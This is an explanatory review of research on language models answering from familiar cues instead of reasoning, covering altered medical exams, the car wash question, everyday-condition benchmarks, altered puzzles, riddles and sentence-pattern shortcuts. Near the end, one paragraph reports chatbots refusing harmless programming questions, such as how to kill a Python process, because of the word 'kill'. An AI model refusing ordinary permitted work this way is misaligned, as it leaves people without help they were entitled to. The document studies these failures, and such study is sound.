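The best scores on the original MedQA are now about 96.5 percent, according to Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard that no longer adds new models. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) left the patient descriptions in MedQA questions unchanged but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of 100 questions. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's correct answers fell from 63 to 57, o3-mini's from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 55 to 29. The other three models, none of them reasoning models, each answered 18 to 25 fewer questions correctly.

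Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of pattern matching, since the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. But the new version is also harder, because a solver can no longer just pick the best option and has to be sure that all the others are wrong. Models may also tend to avoid "none" options. Replacing a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers" would help to check this, because the correct answer would still be listed. The drop suggests that models rely on seeing the answer they expect, but it doesn't show that a word in the case misled them.

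*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 new questions, many of which combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer. In one, a patient with no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and can cause bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed, which is impossible in this patient. In a question about blood pressure and an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 claimed that a specialised cuff can measure blood pressure on the forehead, but no such cuff exists.

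DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models, with 52 percent. O1 scored 48 percent, although it is at the top of Vals AI's list for MedQA. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The questions also have no unaltered versions for comparison, and 53 of them include the option of seeking more information, so a model can lose points just by acting too soon.

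### Comparisons with doctors

Five doctors, given two hours to answer all 100 mARC-QA questions, averaged 66 percent, higher than any model. On 20 questions, most of the doctors were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20 and reliably wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues note that on the nine, the model followed the constraints in the question while most of the doctors did not. Five doctors are too few to represent the profession, and the questions describe patients they would rarely see.

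Script concordance tests are closer to the Bayesian example. As PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* explains, the test-taker reads a case, gets new information, and judges how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the argument for a treatment. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, tested ten models on 750 such questions. The best scored 67.8 percent, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models did as well as first- or second-year medical students but worse than senior residents and experts. They treated irrelevant details as important about 90 percent of the time. A model that does this will probably also give too much weight to a misleading word, though these questions don't test that separately.

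Models can also do well on difficult, unaltered cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested o1-preview on 143 case discussions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3 percent of them and ranked it first in 52 percent. The journal tends to choose puzzling cases for this series, so a model that always named the most typical disease would have done badly. Memorised answers probably don't explain the result, because the score was not significantly lower for cases published after the model's training data ended.

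*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) points out that doctors learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or different. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave six models the related task of making the smallest change to a case that would change its answer. Of 900 attempts, 672 failed. In 385 of those, the answer stayed the same, so the models had often picked a finding that didn't decide the case. In another 175, they changed more than they needed to.

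## Obvious cues against unstated conditions in everyday advice

Unlike the altered medical cases, where the prompt includes the decisive finding, everyday questions often depend on a condition that the person asking takes for granted and doesn't mention. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" He put the question to ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four told him to walk. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

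In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the same question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 models correctly chose driving. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

Some right answers were given for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument in all ten repeats but chose walking every time. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

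Wunderlich also had a survey company give 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5 percent chose driving. More than a quarter of people missed the condition too, at least when answering a quick survey. GPT-5 did about as well as the respondents overall, with seven correct answers out of ten.

In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned it from the internet. But in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes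 were still for walking. Some models may have memorised the answer, so a proper test needs new questions.

### The distance sweep

Li and colleagues measured how strongly the distance pulls models towards walking. They used seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. After each question they started the model's reply with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

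*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The scores are log-odds of walking over driving, so zero means even odds and +2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave higher odds to walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave higher odds to driving in all six, with an average of −2.4.

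The researchers then varied the distance over 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models about getting coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. If the need to bring the car governed the choice, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance and its curve would be flat. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score:

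*s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + δ

Here *d* is the distance and δ is a shift towards driving. The average δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. The table gives the scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which the model prefers to drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
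| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's score still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B's score shifted slightly less, but it got the question right because its score had hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. If it had started from Qwen3-32B's coffee score of 8.4, the same shift would have left it at 8.4 − 2.5 = +5.9, firmly in favour of walking.

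The shift is less constant than the researchers' description, "roughly constant", suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but 4.9 on average. The correlation between the curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, but correlation only compares their shapes and would be just as high if the condition had halved the effect of distance. The safer conclusion is that no model had a flat curve, so the condition alone did not determine the answer in any of them.

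The scores also don't predict what a model will write. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. His question had a different distance and format, but the sweep also measures the model's preference before it has written any answer of its own, and that preference may change once it starts giving reasons.

An earlier version of the paper emphasized that, in the six failing models, changing the distance in the question had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the purpose of the trip. The researchers now say that this ratio depends heavily on how they altered the text. The high figures come from replacing 100 metres with 100 kilometres and "get my car washed" with "buy a coffee". It is no surprise that such an enormous change in distance had a large effect. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio was between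 1.2 and 19. For Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 9.2 to 1.2.

A cue of this kind doesn't always determine the answer. Another sweep varied how far someone had to take a large purchase home. The scores again followed the distance, but the shift toward the workable option was so large that four of six models chose it at every distance.

### Which conditions models miss

To measure how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions about everyday matters such as shopping, travel and work. Each of its 142 basic scenarios combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated condition. Fourteen models answered 84.2 percent of these correctly on average. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.5 percent, when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. For other kinds of condition, such as whether a shop is open or offers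 the service, the averages were between 82 and 93 percent. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy fell from 84.3 percent with a weak cue to 70.0 percent with a strong one.

HOB cannot show whether a model answers correctly because it considered the condition or because it tends to choose the cautious option. The researchers wrote versions without the condition, but only 4 of the 100 they checked were close enough to the originals to count as clean pairs. The grading was also a problem because the language model judging the answers knew which condition each scenario was about. In a later check, a judge with this information marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the condition was absent.

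Their second test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs that differ by a very small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which is light enough to carry. The models choose between two labelled options, so a simple program can read their answers. The car wash scenario seems to have been left out. Its HOB code is listed among 15 scenarios rejected because they failed the human raters' check even after a rewrite.

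The researchers score each model by its selectivity, *S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> is its ordinary accuracy and *p*<sub>R</sub> its over-application rate. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so its *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1.00, but it acted on absent conditions in 18 percent of cases. Its selectivity is therefore 0.82 and its paired accuracy 0.91, so ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by 0.09.

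The last column of the table gives *p*<sub>A</sub> for the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be present.

| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | *S* | *p*<sub>A</sub>, object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
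| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstates their performance. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' score of 0.867 is also too high, because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

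Models missed conditions mostly in scenarios where an object has to be present. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of those conditions and almost none of the others. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46 percent of the time. Over-applications were about equally common for every kind of condition. The breakdown covers only sixteen scenarios and the researchers call it exploratory, but HOB shows the same weakness.

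### Impossible tasks with many numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "salience bias" for a model's tendency to calculate with conspicuous details and overlook what the task requires. Its test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 impossible tasks written as ordinary planning problems full of numbers, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan.

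Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent. Eight models scored below 30 percent. These figures don't show how often the error happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that had already made a model fail. The tasks also have no solvable versions, so a model that called every task impossible would score 100 percent.

Models failed more often on questions with more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers lead models to calculate, but the comparison is between different questions. Adding numbers to the same question would be a better test.

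Models sometimes recognised the trap and supplied a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2 percent of the cases where it recognised the trap, but this figure excludes cases where recognising it led the model to refuse. Including those cases lowers the rate to about 56 percent for GLM-5.1, and from 53 to about 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers then returned to cases in which four models had already mentioned the problem and asked them about the relevant fact without the planning task. More than 90 percent of the answers were now correct, so the models mostly had the knowledge. That is hardly surprising given how the cases were chosen. The result is weaker evidence about the more common failures, in which a model never noticed anything wrong.

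### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Jo first came across the car wash question while testing InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk", and he wanted to know which part of its instructions was responsible. He tested different instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running 20 trials of each with the car wash 100 metres away.

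Without instructions, the model was never right. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding a description of the user, which mentioned that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 30 percent. The STAR method, a standard way of structuring interview answers, makes the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. It raised the score to 85 percent without adding any facts. All 17 correct answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Combining every part of the instructions raised the score to 100 percent.

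In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the method on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the STAR prompt, which is about ten lines long, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. He then used InterviewMate's current instructions, which contain the same method among more than 60 lines on style, length and content. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

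Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to answer first and reason later. In a separate manual test, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But in the 20 trials with the first profile, no reply mentioned this requirement, so none followed a hasty answer with correct reasoning. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which could also have contributed. Removing the answer-first instructions from the long prompt would show how much they matter.

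The short prompt doesn't work on every model either. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried it on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, which recommended walking in all 40 random trials, with and without extended reasoning. Across all the prompts he tried, 194 of 210 answers recommended walking. Extended reasoning appeared to help in an early run, but the model had run out of space before answering in many trials, and most of the apparent benefit disappeared when he raised the limit.

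None of Jo's experiments included a trip that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored 100 percent. The "task" lines suggest that STAR does more than make the model recommend driving, but only a test that pairs both kinds of trip could confirm this.

Li and colleagues ran such a test on CORE-100 with four models and three added instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, with breaking the goal into steps raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Listing the conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score on HOB by 9 points, but on CORE-100 it lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04 because the model over-applied conditions more often.

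A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most conspicuous object or place was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. The harm would not have been visible in a test that used only questions in which the condition holds.

Llama 4 Scout's results show that a single total can be misleading. Instructing the model to list the conditions raised the share of HOB questions it answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2 to 57.8 percent, but the whole gain came from questions without a hidden condition. On questions with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent.

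These results are evidence against quick fixes, but the format of CORE-100 may have made the instructions less effective. Models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason before replying couldn't list the conditions before choosing. Jo suspects the same answer-before-reasoning order in InterviewMate's instructions. GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve on the scenarios where an object must be present, yet listing the conditions raised its overall *p*<sub>A</sub> by only 0.004. Letting it write the list before choosing would test whether the format limited the gain.

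### Association or missing inference

The car wash error is an override in a slightly different sense from the "right angle" error, because the 60-degree angle is stated in the carpenter's problem, but the model has to infer that the car must be at the car wash. A model can therefore fail the car wash question because the short distance prompts the answer "walk", because it doesn't infer the condition, or for both reasons.

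The sweep partly supports the first explanation. The models' preference for walking varies with the distance, and hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. But the models respond in an orderly way to 14 different distances, so the cue isn't a particular word. They seem to have learned something closer to a rule of thumb that people walk short distances and drive long ones, which works well for a trip to get coffee.

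Word associations may also push models towards driving. The car wash question contains the word "car", which often goes with "drive", and the coffee question doesn't, so some or all of the shift towards driving could come from the word rather than from understanding the condition. Replacing "get my car washed" with "buy a coffee" removes the condition but leaves the car wash in the question. If the condition caused the shift, this change should consistently push models towards walking, but Li and colleagues found that changes to the purpose had small effects in inconsistent directions. A sweep comparing washing the car with buying a gift card at the same car wash would separate the two explanations better than the coffee shop comparison does.

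Results on CORE-100 suggest that models fail to infer the unstated condition. When the researchers added a clause stating it, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, all ten models chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80 to 97 percent, although the misleading cue was still there. Adding an irrelevant clause about the colour of the couch's cover made almost no difference. If the cue could override a stated condition, stating it should not have helped so much.

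Jo's experiment with the user profile supports the same conclusion. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway helped only a little, whereas stating that the task was to get the car to the car wash nearly always led to the right answer. The model had the car's location but failed to connect it with the purpose of the trip, and the short distance suggested an easy answer that didn't require that connection.

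Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that models represent the condition internally but often don't use it. Their simple classifiers, trained on the internal states of two open models, distinguished prompts with the condition from prompts without it with 94.5 and 88.0 percent accuracy. This doesn't prove that the models inferred the condition, because a model's internal states can differ between a prompt about a couch and one about a lamp even if the model hasn't inferred that nobody can carry the couch.

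## Familiar wording that calls up a stored answer

A well-known puzzle describes 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, and the third changes every third one, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. The pattern continues through the 100th person. Ten lockers end up open, because only lockers with square numbers (1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100) change an odd number of times.

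If only the first two people walk past, 50 lockers stay open and perfect squares don't matter. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that Google's Gemini answered 10 to this version too. No single word in the puzzle is misleading, so the cue seems to be the text as a whole.

Familiar wording can mislead a model in at least three ways. The model can recall the answer to a known puzzle, as Gemini apparently did with the lockers. It can treat a question as a trick because it sounds like a riddle. Or it can infer the subject from the grammar of a sentence, for example by treating any sentence built like "Where is Paris located?" as a question about countries. Recall requires the original puzzle to have been in the training text, but the other two errors could also occur on new questions.

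### Famous puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and lightly edited each one into an "unpuzzle" with an obvious answer. One of the original puzzles has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

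Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third. The difference between any two colours therefore stays the same or changes by 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15. Every purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but used the argument from the original puzzle. It showed that the rule about multiples of 3 excludes purple and yellow as the final colour but not maroon, and concluded that maroon must be possible. Its answer left out the simple solution of pairing purple with yellow. A test that scored only final answers would count this as a success.

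The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The last two columns cover only 64 unpuzzles with simple answers. The researchers also rewrote these in a new setting with the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet.

| Model | Originals (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | Same logic, new setting (64) |
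|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy versions. Four people read the solutions and marked any material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle. Their counts imply that about four in five of the wrong answers by o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained such material. In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 wrote out almost the entire solution to the original puzzle. This is good evidence that recall caused most of the errors.

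The scores are less useful as a measure of how often this happens. The instructions for writing unpuzzles were to check that the change still misled large models, and to try again if it didn't. The rewritten versions went through the opposite filter, since the model that rewrote them normally had to be able to answer them. These filters probably inflated the gain from the new setting, which was between 5 and 19 points for the nine models tested. Even in the new setting, the best model got a fifth of these supposedly obvious questions wrong, so familiar wording isn't the only cause of failure.

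*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar drops. Changing one phrase in simple school-level problems could reduce the performance of leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, by 60 percent.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 famous puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the best of them, o3, solved only 59.7 percent of the variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 percent and GPT-4o 29.5 percent.

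In one of the original problems, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely combinations of directions, and the ants avoid a collision only in the two where they all go the same way round, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the probability is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 to the variant.

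Some of the expected answers are questionable. In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions have gone three years without food and are dead. The models still chose the lions and wrongly claimed that three days without food would kill them or leave them harmless. But the expected answer is the first room, apparently because the fires are in fireplaces, and many careful readers would reject that too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that people do better than models on the variants, but they don't give a score for people.

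### Questions that sound like riddles

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs like this one, each with a genuine riddle and a look-alike that has a plain answer. They asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people, who answered six questions each on paper. The table shows five of the models, the average of all nine, and the people. The last column comes from a separate memory test, in which each model was given the first 40 percent of a genuine riddle and had to continue it word for word.

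| | Genuine riddles right (%) | Look-alikes right (%) | Riddles continued almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | – |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

The models averaged 67.9 percent over both kinds of question and the people 65.8 percent, so an overall score would have hidden the difference in how they answered. The models gave a trick answer to 49.7 percent of the look-alikes and 82.7 percent of the genuine riddles. The people gave one to 11.6 percent of the look-alikes and 63.3 percent of the genuine riddles. Subtracting the look-alike rate from the riddle rate, as in the selectivity measure *S*, gives 0.33 for the models and 0.52 for the people. A perfect solver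 would get about 0.83, because the answer key lists a literal answer for five of the genuine riddles.

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. Fascendini and colleagues found that when a model reproduced a riddle one standard deviation more closely, its odds of a right answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) were 1.43 times as high for the riddle and 0.76 times as high for its look-alike. From the average scores, that would be a rise from 85 to 89 percent on the riddle and a fall from 51 to 44 percent on the look-alike.

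We would expect this if models recall the original answer, but the effect is small compared with the 34-point gap between the two kinds of question, perhaps partly because the memory test misses some of what the models learned. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost word for word, but it closely paraphrased many others and may well have stored their answers.

Remembering riddles well doesn't always lead to the error either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved 86 percent of the look-alikes, in which the question had changed, while Claude solved 35 percent.

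The study can't show how much of the problem comes from recall and how much from the riddle-like style, because its category of trick answers includes both familiar ones, such as "the horse is called Sunday", and any new wordplay a model invents. New questions that sound like riddles but have no famous original would separate the two, since a model could only be reacting to the style.

The comparison with people is also limited because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. They therefore compared models that had probably seen many of the riddles with people who mostly hadn't. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle five times might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday". None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results describe quick answers.

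A few items are odd, but not enough to explain the gap. One original riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The solution is to spell the word "that". The look-alike changes the R's to T's. Its official literal answer is no, because "that" contains a T, but this answer still relies on the pun.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A question's grammar can indicate its topic because people tend to ask certain kinds of question in certain ways. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a text. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. When asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has much the same pattern but no meaning, a model they had trained still answered "France".

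To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague. Paris, for example, would be "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. Without a word like "located", the sentence pattern was the main clue to what kind of answer to give.

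The researchers then changed the sentences in several ways and measured how often the model still gave the stored answer. They also put facts of one kind into the sentence pattern of another. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Change to the sentence | Stored answer given, usual pattern (%) | Stored answer given, another subject's pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
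| None | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 84 | 50 |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. The two smaller models behaved the same way, with 90 percent each. This is the study's most convincing result, because a model that used the meaning should have changed its answer.

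But random words produced the stored answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time, depending on the model, so the Paris example is real but unusual. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough by itself, random words should have worked about as well as synonyms. The effective cue seems to be a fluent sentence with a familiar structure. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In the controlled test, this was much truer of the reversed sentences than of the random ones.

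The drop in the last column is harder to interpret. If a sentence says only that Paris has an established relationship with something, "France" is a reasonable way to finish it, but so are "the Seine" and "fashion". The training gave the model little besides the sentence pattern to choose between them, so following the pattern was a sensible solution to the task. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link, but not how often ordinary training text creates one.

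Shaib and colleagues tested released models with instructions from FlanV2, a collection of tasks that developers use for fine-tuning. One task is to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. For each tweet, they sorted the instructions by whether the model had answered correctly with them, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. After this change, GPT-4o scored 69 percent with the instructions that had worked before and 36 percent with those that had not. OLMo-2-7B scored 85 and 48 percent.

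The sorting makes this comparison weak. A model that failed with one instruction will probably fail again with a slightly reworded version, whatever the reason for the first failure. The drop shows that the models are sensitive to a task's wording, but not that grammar is responsible. GPT-4o's results on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, also don't fit the theory well, because it did better when random words replaced the instruction (89 percent) than when synonyms did (44 percent).

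The researchers call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2, and they tested no reasoning models. They also report that links between sentence patterns and topics can weaken the effect of safety training.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

Someone who gets a slightly altered version of a famous puzzle might reasonably assume the writer made a mistake. Suppose that for every person who changes 13 chameleons to 15 on purpose, ten people do it by accident. Answering the original puzzle would then give ten out of eleven people the answer they wanted. On this view, answering the original is a sensible guess about what the person meant, and it is unfair to mark the model wrong for it.

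Some answers support this. One model's solution to the ant puzzle says that it interprets "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". A person might do the same, since nobody picks randomly from one option. Because this answer states its assumption, the reader can object to it. A model that answers a different question without saying so is less helpful, even if its guess about the typing error is reasonable.

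Moving the puzzle to a new setting doesn't show why a model failed the chameleon version. A model that solves the version about football fans can do the logic, so the chameleon wording may have called up a stored answer. But the model would also solve the football version if it had taken the chameleon puzzle for a misprint of the famous original, because the football version has no famous original to restore.

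Larger edits are a better test of whether typing errors explain the failures. The easy locker puzzle leaves out 98 of the 100 people, which a typing error wouldn't do. One of the genuine riddles describes something with cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish, and the answer is a map. The look-alike includes the houses, trees and fish, so the writer would have had to make three matching mistakes. If models fail as often on changes like these as on changes of a single number, typing errors can't be the main explanation. Fascendini and colleagues don't break down their results this way, but someone could check using their published data.

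The written solutions can also rule out the typing-error reading in some cases. O1 calculated with 15, 15 and 17 in the chameleon puzzle, so it had accepted the new numbers and kept only the old method. The models that chose the room with the lions repeated that the animals had gone three days without food, but drew the conclusion that would follow from three years. In another unpuzzle, Linda is explicitly described as active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. O1 recognised a version of a famous probability problem, described the original options, and chose "bank teller" because that is the right answer to the original.

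The most direct approach is to tell the model that the change is intentional. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle with an explicit note that it is not the Tower of Hanoi, the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model took the note for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In a puzzle about breeding rabbits, a model changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile", which turned the question back into the famous one about Fibonacci numbers. The paper calls this behaviour "input distrust". The models assumed a mistake, which was no longer reasonable because the text had ruled it out.

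These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. Researchers could test whether models treat the altered wording as a typing error by adding "the wording is exactly as intended" to half of the altered puzzles and comparing the error rates. That explanation can't account for overrides in questions with no famous original, such as the car wash question when it was new or the altered medical cases.

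## Words that colour a reply or trigger a refusal

A word in a prompt can push the reply in an odd direction even when the prompt has no single right answer. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it wrote "school bus driver". It named "eucalyptus leaves" as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, and when a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, it wrote that she had a hurt ankle the next day. The researchers call it semantic leakage when a word influences a part of the reply to which it is irrelevant.

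Word associations can also cause refusals. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program, but a chatbot may refuse because requests with the word "kill" are often about violence.

### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues paired each test prompt with a control prompt that leaves out the suspicious word. In the koala example, the control is just "His favorite food is". They converted the word and both completions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared the lists. A common measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is

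cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

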